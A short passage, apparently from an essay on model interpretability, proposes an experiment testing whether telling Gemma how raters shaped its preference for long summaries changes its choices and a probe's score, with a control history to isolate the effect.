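If the model stopped choosing long summaries while the probe's score stayed high, it would resemble someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and no longer trusts how they look. This would be the best evidence so far that something in the model works like a seeming. If the score fell along with the choices, the preference would look more like a belief the model had revised. If nothing changed, the preference might be a bare disposition, or the model might not have connected the news with its own behaviour.

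The test would need a control, because any unflattering remark about long summaries might change Gemma's choices and the probe's score, as one sentence about hating cheese did. The researchers would have to compare the true history with an equally unflattering one in which the raters had rewarded long summaries because those summaries helped people. Only a model sensitive to the origin of its preference should respond differently to the two histories.
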